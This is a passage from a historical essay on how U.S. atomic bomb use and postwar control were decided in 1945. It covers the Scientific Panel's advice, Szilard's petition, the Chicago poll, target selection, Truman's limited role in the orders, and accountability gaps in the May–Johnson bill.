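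The Panel replied on 16 June, in two pages that Oppenheimer signed for all four members. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) first advised the government to tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed about whether to use it on Japan. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the bomb and feared that immediate military use would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others favored immediate military use to save American lives, and thought it would improve the chances of preventing war altogether.

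The four men felt closer to the latter group. They could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In their final paragraph, they wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights in such questions and "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power presented.

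This disclaimer of special competence fits badly with the recommendation, which had just answered two questions outside physics in a single sentence. Physicists could estimate how an explosion would look from a given distance, how likely a bomb was to fail, and when the next one would be ready. But they needed to understand Japan's government to say whether seeing an explosion would make Japan surrender. Calling the alternatives unacceptable also meant judging how many deaths, and whose, were worth risking for a better chance of controlling the bomb later.

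In the Scientific Panel's defence, the Interim Committee had asked for its opinion on the use of the bomb, which was more than a technical question, and its members said openly that their being scientists should count for little. Franck's group had also disclaimed authority and then given firm advice. But Franck and his colleagues explained their reasons at length, so that a politician could disagree with any of them, and they asked the government to take up the question. The Panel did not describe any demonstration it had considered. Its members told the government, in effect, that it could stop looking for an alternative, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation.

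Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report, but he probably knew its gist, because his assistant George Harrison summarised its basic arguments for him on 26 June. The committee had already met by then. According to Burr, many scientists on both sides of the argument agreed that the United States should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and the committee had come to agree. But Franck's group got no answer on the use of the bomb. Rabinowitch later said that they had felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

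### Szilard, Byrnes and the petition

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had been trying to reach a President since March. In a memorandum meant for Roosevelt, he warned that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs in along the American coast and truck them into the cities. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to see Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, and was sent to James Byrnes instead.

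In a later recollection of the meeting, quoted by Byers, Szilard said that Byrnes was worried about the Soviet hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that American possession of the bomb "would render the Russians more manageable". As Szilard left, he told his companions that the world would be much better off if he had been born in America and become Secretary of State, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, observes that Franck's group and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Russians, though they disagreed about whether the shock would help.

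Byrnes was a politician and the President's personal representative, not a military tactician. One of the scientists told him in person about their concerns over the arms race, and soon afterwards he proposed the recommendation to use the bomb. In his case, the scientists' problem was that one of the most influential politicians had listened and disagreed, not that politicians were shut out of the decision.

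In July, Szilard shifted from strategic arguments to moral ones. The version of his petition excerpted in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman to rule out using the bomb "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people at the Met Lab signed it. He also sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he admitted that the petition had only a small chance of changing anything. But he noted that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that American scientists could protest without risking their lives or liberty. He argued that because the public did not know about the choice, those who had worked on atomic power "alone are in a position to form an opinion".

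Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, refused to help Szilard with the petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) told him that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". Some people at Oak Ridge drew up a counter-petition, asking whether the men risking their lives in the Pacific were not entitled to the weapons the project had designed for them. Szilard had no good answer to this in his letter, where he had set aside arguments of expediency, including the soldiers' lives, as too complicated for a short petition.

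Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he wanted Truman to weigh "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed, including Nickson but none of the other five members of Franck's committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge. Unlike the Franck Report, the new version made the terms of surrender part of the decision about the bomb, as Ralph Bard's dissent had three weeks earlier.

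Truman was in Europe and never saw the petition. Groves, who already had Szilard under surveillance, wrote to Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell on 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, seeking evidence to use against him (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). After the war someone in the project sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, reasonably concludes that the lists were for retaliation. Szilard tried to publish the text in August 1945, but the Manhattan District told him to treat it as secret again. He complained that the District's definition of a secret included anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity.

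### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know what the Met Lab's scientists thought, and at his suggestion the chemist Farrington Daniels polled them in July. Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, and each person put the number of the closest option into an envelope. Foreign Policy in Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* puts the number asked at 250. There were 150 votes, which Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported to Compton as follows. (He dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday.)

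| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective for bringing prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
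| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side can quote these figures. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, which was close to the government's plan. But only 13% wanted to keep it out of the war altogether, and just three people chose to keep it secret, as Franck's group had recommended to those pessimistic about international control. Most of the ambiguity comes from the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan," which could mean an explosion over a naval base or over a city. One could even describe Hiroshima as such a demonstration, since Japan had three days to surrender before Nagasaki. Daniels's options also left out the peace terms, the main condition in Szilard's petition. The poll does show that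 scientists were divided, as the Panel had reported, and that most of those who voted wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the full use of the bomb.

### How the forecasts held up

The Franck Report predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start once they knew about the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast was much better than Groves's twenty years. It was right partly because Soviet spies had shortened the work, whereas the report had expected Soviet scientists to retrace the American steps on their own.

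The Franck Report also estimated that a rival might draw even in eight or ten years if the Americans kept working hard. This was badly wrong about numbers of weapons. By von Hippel's figures, the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 fission bombs in early 1956, and the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many. The Soviet Union did not match the American peak of the 1960s, more than 30,000 warheads, for another two decades. But the report had also argued that superior numbers would not make the country safe, and several hundred bombs were more than enough to destroy the hundred five-square-mile blocks in its warning, if the Soviet Union could deliver them.

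The Franck Report underestimated the bomb's power. It predicted that in ten years a bomb with perhaps 20 kilograms of explosive material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Five weeks later the test in New Mexico produced roughly that force from about six kilograms of plutonium. Groves had told Stimson in April to expect up to 20,000 tons from the first bombs, so secrecy between the project's laboratories may have kept the Chicago group from knowing how powerful the weapon would be.

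The Franck Report's prediction of an immediate nuclear arms race is the hardest to judge. Stalin had not given his atomic programme high priority before Hiroshima. Afterwards he reportedly said that "the balance has been destroyed", and he put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. Yet David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme whom von Hippel quotes, believes that nothing the United States could have done would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb. Von Hippel answers that the race need not have grown so large, since Stalin died in 1953 and his successors were less paranoid.

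If Holloway is right, a demonstration on a desert island would not have produced the agreement Franck hoped for. The pessimist's argument for keeping quiet holds up better. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project well before August 1945, but he did not make his own programme a high priority until the Americans had destroyed a city. Keeping quiet might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb, though nobody can say by how long, and a public demonstration would probably have lost much of that delay.

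## Who ordered the atomic bombings

The Interim Committee could only advise, and the protests of the scientists who disagreed with it never reached Truman. General Thomas Handy signed the order to bomb Japan on 25 July 1945, after Groves had drafted it and Stimson and Marshall had approved it. Truman knew the attack was coming and let it go ahead, but he never signed any order to use the bomb.

### The Target Committee

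Groves, who was in charge of building the bomb, also took charge of planning its use, though he had not expected to. In Groves and Freed (1963), the transcript of an interview for an NBC documentary, he recalled telling Marshall early in 1945 that it was time to start planning, and asking for two General Staff officers to do the work. Marshall asked whether there was any reason Groves could not do it himself. Groves said there was not, and he received no other instructions about drawing up the war plan. He thought Marshall wanted to avoid letting more people into the secret.

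Groves appointed a Target Committee of officers and scientists that included his deputy, General Thomas Farrell. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption* (2025), Groves explained that the targets should be places whose bombing would most weaken the Japanese people's will to fight, and that they should also be military in nature. So that the project could measure the bomb's effects, the targets should be undamaged by earlier raids, and the first target should be large enough for the destruction to end inside the city.

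The physicist J. C. Stearns, who served on Franck's committee in Chicago a month later, presented the candidates at the meetings of 10 and 11 May. He had looked for important targets that were in urban areas more than three miles across, could be damaged effectively by a blast, and were unlikely to be attacked by ordinary bombers before August. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* lists the committee's first four choices as Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. The committee considered it an advantage that Kyoto's million people were "more apt to appreciate the significance of such a weapon". Hiroshima was an army depot and port, and the hills beside it might focus the blast enough to destroy a large part of the city.

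The committee agreed that any small, strictly military target would have to lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed. It recommended Kyoto as a target. It also discussed bombing the Emperor's palace, but decided that a proposal to do so should come from "authorities on military policy".

### How Stimson removed Kyoto

Stimson learned of the target list on 30 May, the day before the Interim Committee discussed Japan, according to Writers in Kyoto's *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (2025). Groves was in Stimson's office on other business when Stimson asked whether he had chosen the targets. Groves said he planned to take his report to Marshall the next morning. Stimson told him to send for it at once. When Groves objected that Marshall should see it first, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin".

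Stimson rejected Kyoto as soon as he heard the name. He had visited the city and admired its ancient culture, though the popular story that he spent his honeymoon there is wrong (Wellerstein, 2023, *Henry Stimson didn’t go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*). Groves argued that a city that size must be doing a lot of war work, and read out figures for its factory space. Stimson then called in Marshall from the next room. Marshall read the target descriptions and did not disagree with Stimson, but Groves had the impression that Marshall thought it made little difference either way.

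Stimson had real authority over the targets, but he exercised it that day because he happened to ask. Otherwise the report would have gone first to Marshall, who apparently had no strong objection to Kyoto as a target. Groves kept asking to target the city, by his own estimate six to twelve times before Stimson left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, Germany, and again by cable afterward. Stimson refused each time and finally cabled that the President agreed with him. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list of four targets.

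### The order of 25 July

The order was put in writing at the Army Air Forces' request. Burr writes that their top commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, and asked Marshall, who was at Potsdam, for formal authorisation. On 22 July Marshall asked Handy, the acting Chief of Staff in Washington, for a draft. Groves wrote it, Handy cabled it to Potsdam on 24 July, and Marshall replied the next day that Stimson had approved it. Britain had already given the consent that the Quebec Agreement required.

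Handy (1945), in *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, told the commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific to deliver the "first special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. Spaatz was to drop further bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Handy cited the direction and approval of Stimson and Marshall, but did not mention any approval by Truman.

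Handy did mention the President in one paragraph, which allowed only Truman and Stimson to release information about the bomb. A field commander therefore needed permission from Washington to issue a press statement about an atomic attack, but could carry out a second attack without further approval.

The order let the officers on Tinian choose the date and which of the four cities to bomb, depending on the weather. The timing of the next bomb depended on how quickly the project could prepare it. In another part of his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief*, Groves recalled that he decided to "take the chance" on the assembly of the second bomb, and that it was ready by the evening of 8 August. Truman did not choose the day or the city for that bomb. Its main target was Kokura, but various problems ruled that city out on 9 August, so the crew flew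 on to Nagasaki, where the bomb killed at least 39,000 people immediately.

Bernstein and Sherwin have argued that Washington's top policymakers could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if they had kept tight control of the bomb instead of delegating it to Groves. They believe Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. The historian Robert Maddox replies that Japanese hardliners could have explained away a single explosion. Even if Maddox is right, nobody in Washington weighed that argument on 8 August before allowing the second bombing to proceed.

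### What Truman approved

Groves wrote in his memoir that Truman's decision amounted to "noninterference", because Truman let the existing plans stand. A few paragraphs later, Groves praised the President's "unsurpassed courage and wisdom" and credited him with personally determining the course of a major operation. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the first fits the documents better, since *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, finds only verbal, informal assent by Truman to plans already under way.

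Truman's handwritten note permitting a release "not sooner than August 2" approved a press statement, though it can look like a strike order. At the end of July, Stimson had cabled Truman that the schedule was moving so fast that the public announcement had to be ready by 1 August (*The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*). The National Archives' Prologue Magazine describes Truman's answer as permission to release that announcement after the Potsdam conference had ended.

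Truman believed that he had made the decision to use the atomic bombs. In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he called it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make, and in 1948 he told the members of the Atomic Energy Commission that he "gave the order" for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a later note, he recalled suggesting at a meeting on 18 June 1945 that the United States should test the bomb, give Japan a chance to surrender and use the bomb if it refused. The official minutes contain only hints of a discussion of the bomb.

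His journal for 25 July is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. In the entry about sparing women and children, Truman (1945) wrote that he had "told" Stimson what to aim at and that they were "in accord". He also ruled out bombing the old capital, Kyoto, or the new one, Tokyo. So he thought he had given an instruction about the target. On the same day, Handy signed an order to attack one of four cities and to continue the attacks as more bombs arrived.

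Truman may not have realised how soon the second attack would come. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram listing when bombs would be ready. As Wellerstein points out, it gave dates of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. These were plutonium bombs, like the one tested in New Mexico. The telegram did not list the uranium bomb, which had a different design and would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed the words "tested type" would have expected one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks. Groves's April report had described both designs, but it was 23 pages long, and Truman's meeting with Groves and Stimson had lasted no more than 45 minutes.

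### 10 August

The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) sent Marshall a memorandum about the next bomb. The project had gained four days in manufacture and expected to ship the last components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. Groves wrote that the bomb should be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, a week earlier than planned.

Marshall wrote his answer on the page: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, Truman said he did so because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

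No one knows exactly when Marshall read the memorandum, and only Wallace recorded Truman's explanation. But Wallace's diary and Marshall's note agree, and they were written independently on the same day. Truman also had a practical reason to stop, because Japan had just offered to surrender if the Emperor kept his powers, and a third bomb might have wrecked the negotiations. According to Wallace, though, Truman spoke about the people the bomb would kill, and the order to stop was the first time he had asserted personal control over its use.

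### Did Truman decide?

Alperovitz and Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice, since he could have tried to end the war in other ways. Burr collects much of the evidence. On 13 June Joseph Grew, then acting Secretary of State, told Truman that failing to clarify the Emperor's future would prolong the war and cause many deaths. In July, American codebreakers were reading cables about the Emperor's wish for Soviet help in ending the war. A draft of the ultimatum to Japan promised that the Emperor could stay, but the version Truman issued at Potsdam did not. Alperovitz argues that top officials knew that such a promise, together with a Soviet declaration of war, would have been enough to end the war. He believes they preferred the bomb mainly because of its effect on the Soviet Union, and cites Truman's wish in May to delay meeting Stalin until after the first test.

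Bernstein, Richard Frank and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa read the cables differently, and all conclude that Japan was far from ready to surrender. Japan's foreign minister was still rejecting unconditional surrender in July, and on 2 August he admitted that his government found it difficult to settle on peace terms. This is a strong argument against the claim that the alternatives would have worked, but it does not refute the claim that Truman could have tried them.

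Bernstein thinks Truman and those around him saw no reason to look for alternatives because they assumed the bomb was a legitimate weapon. In his view, any leverage over Moscow was a "bonus". Norris likewise thinks the decision was to leave existing plans alone. The main evidence for their view is that no one formally reviewed the question. Groves recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff never formally considered the operation, partly for secrecy and partly because Admiral Leahy did not believe the bomb would work. He also wrote that the government became increasingly committed to using the bomb as it put more money and effort into the project.

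The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sherwin and Alperovitz are right about the diplomacy, and Bernstein and Norris are right about the bombing. Truman made real diplomatic choices at Potsdam, including what to offer Japan and when, but he fitted his diplomacy to a bombing plan that he took as given. When Stimson showed him the bomb schedule on 24 July, Truman said that it gave him "his cue" for issuing the ultimatum.

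Wellerstein (2025) takes the argument further in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, asking how much Truman understood and concluding that he sincerely took Hiroshima for a military target. In *A "purely military" target*, Wellerstein (2018) traced the mistake to conversations in which Stimson contrasted Kyoto, a civilian city, with Hiroshima, a military one, and Truman read too much into the contrast. Wellerstein also cites a sample announcement, given to Truman before the attack, that named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". On this account, Truman's order of 10 August was his reaction to learning what the bomb had done.

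The argument has mostly persuaded reviewers. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls it the book's most original and provocative, though he finds the book less thorough on 1945 to 1950 and wants more evidence of Truman's influence on later presidents. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, thinks Wellerstein makes a strong case, and describes Truman's assent to the target list as "deciding without actually choosing". The phrase comes from Warner Schilling's article on the hydrogen bomb, and Lauder is surprised that Wellerstein does not cite it.

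There is evidence against Wellerstein too. Stimson had told Truman in April that one bomb could destroy a city, and on 6 June he told him he was worried that ordinary bombing might leave no city intact enough to show the weapon's power. It is hard to see how Truman could still have expected an attack on a naval base after that. Bernstein and Frank suggest that he either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the targets. We cannot tell from the journal which of these explanations is right. All of them are possible only because nobody had to describe the target plainly to Truman and get his answer before the bombers took off.

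### Standing plans and express authority

Under the order of 25 July, the bombing would continue unless someone stopped it, even if the President was busy or misinformed, or said nothing. The project staff could finish a bomb, the forecasters could find a clear day and the crew could take off without any of them deciding whether to destroy another city.

On the morning of 8 August Stimson briefed Truman on the destruction of Hiroshima, and Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" on his shoulders. They discussed both how to speed Japan's surrender and what law would be needed to control atomic energy after the war. In his summary of the meeting, Burr mentions no discussion of whether to drop the second bomb, which exploded over Nagasaki about eleven hours later.

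After Marshall's note, the third bomb could no longer be dropped unless the President expressly approved it. Such a rule helps when the person in charge understands the plan poorly, because an attack no longer goes ahead just because he didn't know to stop it. Had the rule been in force before Nagasaki, someone would have had to ask Truman, two days after Hiroshima, whether to drop the second bomb, though he might well have agreed.

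The new rule gave Truman no better information and did not require him to consult anyone, and the government did not adopt it as formal policy until 1948. It also covered only the release of the bomb over Japan, so work on the third bomb continued. *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2023) retells Groves's account, in which he and Marshall agreed to hold back the shipment of material for the third bomb until noon on 13 August. At noon, by this account, Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson, and neither he nor Handy thought he had the authority to delay any longer. Groves says he held the material back anyway and told Handy that he was exceeding his instructions.

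Wellerstein doubts that Groves deserves credit for restraint, because records from the time show him doing all he could to get the next bomb ready. Yet even in Groves's own account, three days after Truman had stopped the bombing, the two generals believed they needed permission to stop the shipment.

On the same day, General John Hull of the War Department's planning staff discussed with one of Groves's officers whether to save the coming bombs for an invasion. Truman had not ruled out using them. *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office*, a British telegram posted by the National Security Archive (2017), describes him on 14 August considering a third atomic attack, hours before he received Japan's surrender.

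## The May–Johnson bill: a part-time commission and a strong administrator

By the time Japan surrendered, the War Department had drafted a law to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it in Congress on 3 October 1945 as the May–Johnson bill. Under the bill, part-time commissioners would set general policy and a full-time administrator would run the plants and laboratories. The public argument was mostly about whether soldiers or civilians would be in charge, but the bill also made it hard to hold the administrator to account, whether a soldier or a civilian held the post.

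### From a 1944 proposal to a draft law

In July 1944 Bush, Conant and Irvin Stewart, Bush's colleague at the Office of Scientific Research and Development, wrote a proposal for controlling atomic energy inside the United States. Conant gave it to Stimson that September. In June 1945 the Interim Committee asked Harrison to prepare legislation, and he brought in two Harvard-trained lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, a private attorney who advised the department.

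Royall and Marbury started from the 1944 proposal and modelled the new organisation on the Manhattan Project. Their draft called for a commission of five civilians and four officers. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. An administrator and a deputy would run the organisation from day to day, and four boards of technically qualified people would advise on military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine. The commission could acquire property, operate plants, conduct research and regulate every form of atomic energy, and it would handle its own security and audits.

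During the war, hardly anyone outside the project could question Groves or the Military Policy Committee. This suited a secret effort with one urgent goal. In peacetime the government would have to choose among goals, such as more bombs, cheaper power or freer research, and the lawyers' draft gave those choices to people over whom voters had little control.

### The meeting of 19 July 1945

The Interim Committee discussed the draft on 19 July, three days after the test in New Mexico. (One online copy of the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* is headed 16 June, but the text gives the date as 19 July and mentions cables to Stimson about the test.) Only four members (Harrison, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton) attended. Stimson was at Potsdam, as was Byrnes, the President's personal representative. Guests outnumbered members, with Groves, Royall and Marbury attending along with two Manhattan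 District lawyers, Lieutenants George Allan and George Duff, who had been in New York gathering material for such a law. Most of those discussing how the country should govern the project therefore ran it or worked for it.

They agreed to pay the commissioners by the day, because salaries might make the positions "susceptible to political pressure". The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year and his deputy about $12,000. Commissioners paid by the day would keep their other jobs, so the administrator and his deputy would be the only full-time leaders.

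The group disagreed about whether military officers should sit on the commission. The draft gave two of the nine seats to the Army and two to the Navy, while Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall defended the military seats, saying that the field was mainly military and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission reflected this. Harrison thought the military advisory board would protect the services well enough, provided the President could hand the whole field to the military in a war or threatened emergency. Groves wanted some members to have military experience but did not insist that they represent the services. The notes record no decision on the four seats, although everyone agreed that no member should represent a particular agency or interest.

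Groves also asked for more freedom for the administrator, who should follow the commission's general rules but "not be required to secure specific approval" for individual decisions. Groves had run the Manhattan Project in much the same way. The notes list his request among the miscellaneous suggestions and record no discussion of it, although it affected the balance of power inside the new body at least as much as the four seats did.

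Conant and Bush were more worried about the universities. Conant thought the draft gave the commission sweeping powers over research, and he wanted a measurable limit below which a university laboratory could use the material freely. Compton suggested basing the limit on the amount of energy an experiment released. The committee agreed that the law should require the commission to define such a limit. Bush wanted the commission to rely on universities for basic research, partly because the draft would otherwise conflict with his plan for a national science foundation, which a senator was putting before Congress that day. He also found the censorship provisions too broad and proposed that the law allow any publication that did not endanger national security. The others generally agreed that too much secrecy might cause the United States to lose its lead.

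The committee modeled the commission's finances on those of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government corporation that ran dams and power stations in the South. The commission would answer to the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, but it could exempt certain spending from detailed accounting by certifying that it was necessary in the national interest. Groves added that the Manhattan District could not produce a complete inventory of its holdings within the three months the draft allowed.

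Bush and Conant had also brought a tentative paper on international control through the United Nations. The committee put it off until after Potsdam, when all the members could attend, but settled the principles of the domestic law without waiting for the absent members. It asked Allan and Duff to redraft the bill to reflect the discussion and further written comments from Bush and Groves.

### What the bill proposed

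The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public and let Royall and Marbury consult more widely. They took the draft to the Attorney General, Bush's office and the Army's chief legal officer. The Interim Committee met again on 28 September to discuss how to get the bill through Congress.

The bill May and Johnson introduced kept the part-time commission and the powerful administrator. It allowed members of the armed forces to serve as administrator and deputy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the posts were meant for civilians, and officers could fill them only if the President declared a threat to security, but other accounts mention no such condition. The bill also emphasised that the administrator must keep his deputy fully informed. Critics suspected that this was because the War Department had an Army officer in mind as administrator and a Navy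 officer as deputy.

The commission would have sole custody of raw materials, plants, equipment, technical information, patents and contracts connected with producing fissionable material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb. A physicist who wanted to work with such material would therefore have to get it from the commission.

The bill set severe penalties for breaking its secrecy rules, though accounts differ on the figures. *The Manhattan Project* gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum gives a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison. Some accounts put the fine at $10,000. The House committee later revised the bill, which may explain part of the disagreement. Under either prison term, a scientist could be jailed for years for telling a colleague something the commission wanted kept secret.

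### Who could stop the administrator?

Suppose the administrator stopped supplying uranium to a university laboratory because he thought its results might help a foreign bomb programme, but the physicist in charge believed the administrator had misunderstood the experiment.

The commissioners could step in by changing the general rules. But under the arrangement Groves wanted, the administrator would not have had to ask them before making a decision, and they might learn of it only at their next meeting, probably from him. The advisory board on research could only advise them that he was wrong. The deputy would know from the start, but he was the administrator's subordinate.

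The President could try to persuade the commissioners, but he could not easily replace them if they refused, because Royall and Marbury had limited his power to remove them. Congress could amend the law or cut the commission's money, but its members would first have to find out what had happened. If the physicist revealed secret information while explaining the case to a newspaper, he could go to prison.

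The commissioners therefore had the most direct power to reverse the decision, but they were part-time and depended on the administrator for much of what they knew. A determined commission could have supervised the administrator more closely by writing narrow rules and demanding regular reports. The limit that Conant and Compton wanted would also have kept many small experiments outside the administrator's control. But these safeguards depended on the commissioners, and nobody outside the commission could easily make them do their job.

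### The case for an insulated commission

Bush and his colleagues wanted to keep politicians at a distance. A history from the National Academies Press describes Bush as intent on protecting scientists' freedom by insulating them from political pressure. Scientists had worked well under his wartime office, but he feared that in peacetime government research would face constant scrutiny from legislators and struggles over funds. A new atomic agency with enormous plants and a large payroll would also tempt politicians to hand out its jobs and contracts. Unpaid, unelected commissioners would find it easier to refuse those politicians.

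Groves argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent people. His argument was plausible, since the head of a university or large company might give the government several days a month but would be much less likely to resign to take a full-time post. Long terms would also suit work that took many years, such as developing a new kind of reactor.

All four committee members at the July meeting had experience running institutions where a board of people with other occupations met occasionally to choose general policy and left the daily work to a full-time chief. Conant and Compton ran universities, Bush headed the Carnegie Institution, which funded scientific research, and Harrison headed the New York Life Insurance Company. The same arrangement probably seemed to them a natural way to run a large technical organisation.

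Unlike a university board, the commission proposed in the May–Johnson bill would have had a legal monopoly over a whole field of science. A professor who dislikes a board's decisions can criticise them in public and move elsewhere. Under the bill, however, no American institution could have supplied a physicist with fissionable material without the commission's consent, and the secrecy rules would have restricted what he could say about it.

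The commissioners would have had something like the job security that protects federal judges from political pressure, but without the procedures that make that security tolerable. Judges usually hear both sides in public and publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. The committee had agreed in July that the commission should not have even quasi-judicial powers.

The strongest argument for insulating the commission was that it would keep politicians from handing out jobs or interfering with experiments. But the commissioners would also have decided how much effort to put into weapons and how much into peaceful uses, which is a political decision. The bill protected both kinds of decision in the same way. It could have kept politicians out of appointments and laboratory work while leaving the President full power to remove commissioners who pursued goals he rejected.

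### Two days of hearings

Truman sent Congress a message on 3 October urging it to pass the law quickly. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, had the bill sent to his committee and held a hearing on 9 October, six days after introducing it. He had initially planned to hold just one hearing.

Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush told the committee that "the present state of world affairs demands a strong United States", and that all peoples would try to catch up in something so powerful. Isaiah Bowman, a geographer and the president of Johns Hopkins University, said that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it". These were good reasons for the government to control the material, but not for giving the President so little control over the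 people who held it.

Bush and Conant had wanted an all-civilian commission in July, but in October they defended a bill that let military officers hold the commission's most powerful posts. They may have thought a flawed law passed quickly was better than none, or that the redrafting had met their main concerns about research. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi, three members of the Scientific Panel, also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

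Fermi's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with his views on government control of research. In its account of the push for civilian control, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes him as saying that scientists were not refusing to work for the government but could not do so, and that "unless research is free and outside of control" the United States would lose its scientific lead. He may have changed his mind, or believed that the commission would use its powers lightly.

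Other veterans of the project, including Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, were furious about the single hearing, which they called a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Protests from scientists and the public persuaded May to add a second day, 18 October, which gave critics from the laboratories a chance to testify. Two days was still very little time for so costly an enterprise. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session* (1945), runs to 141 pages.

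Szilard and the Met Lab physicist Herbert Anderson told the committee that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of atomic research. Szilard also presented a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. It argued that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible "to the President or any other authority" in making and enforcing policy. It added that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because their own security rules could stop anyone from disclosing what they had done.

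The petition described the problem more precisely than the complaint about military control did. It identified how the secrecy rules further weakened supervision that was already weak, because an official who decides what is secret can hide his own mistakes from the people who might correct them. The Army's censoring of the Franck Report a few months later showed that this fear was realistic. The petition's claim that the commission would answer to no authority was somewhat too strong, since Congress could always change the law.

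The bill told the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science, but a larger group of scientists and workers, from Los Alamos and other laboratories as well, objected that "no method is provided" for enforcing these instructions. Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago scientists had enlisted, also objected that such a bill "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". Bush had argued in July for leaving basic research to the universities, but under this bill he and other scientists would have had to trust the commissioners to do so.

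### How military was the bill?

Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge thought the bill would keep nuclear research under military control, which they had tolerated during the war but would not accept in peacetime. *Time* reported that they thought the bill's emphasis on secrecy reflected the Army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power.

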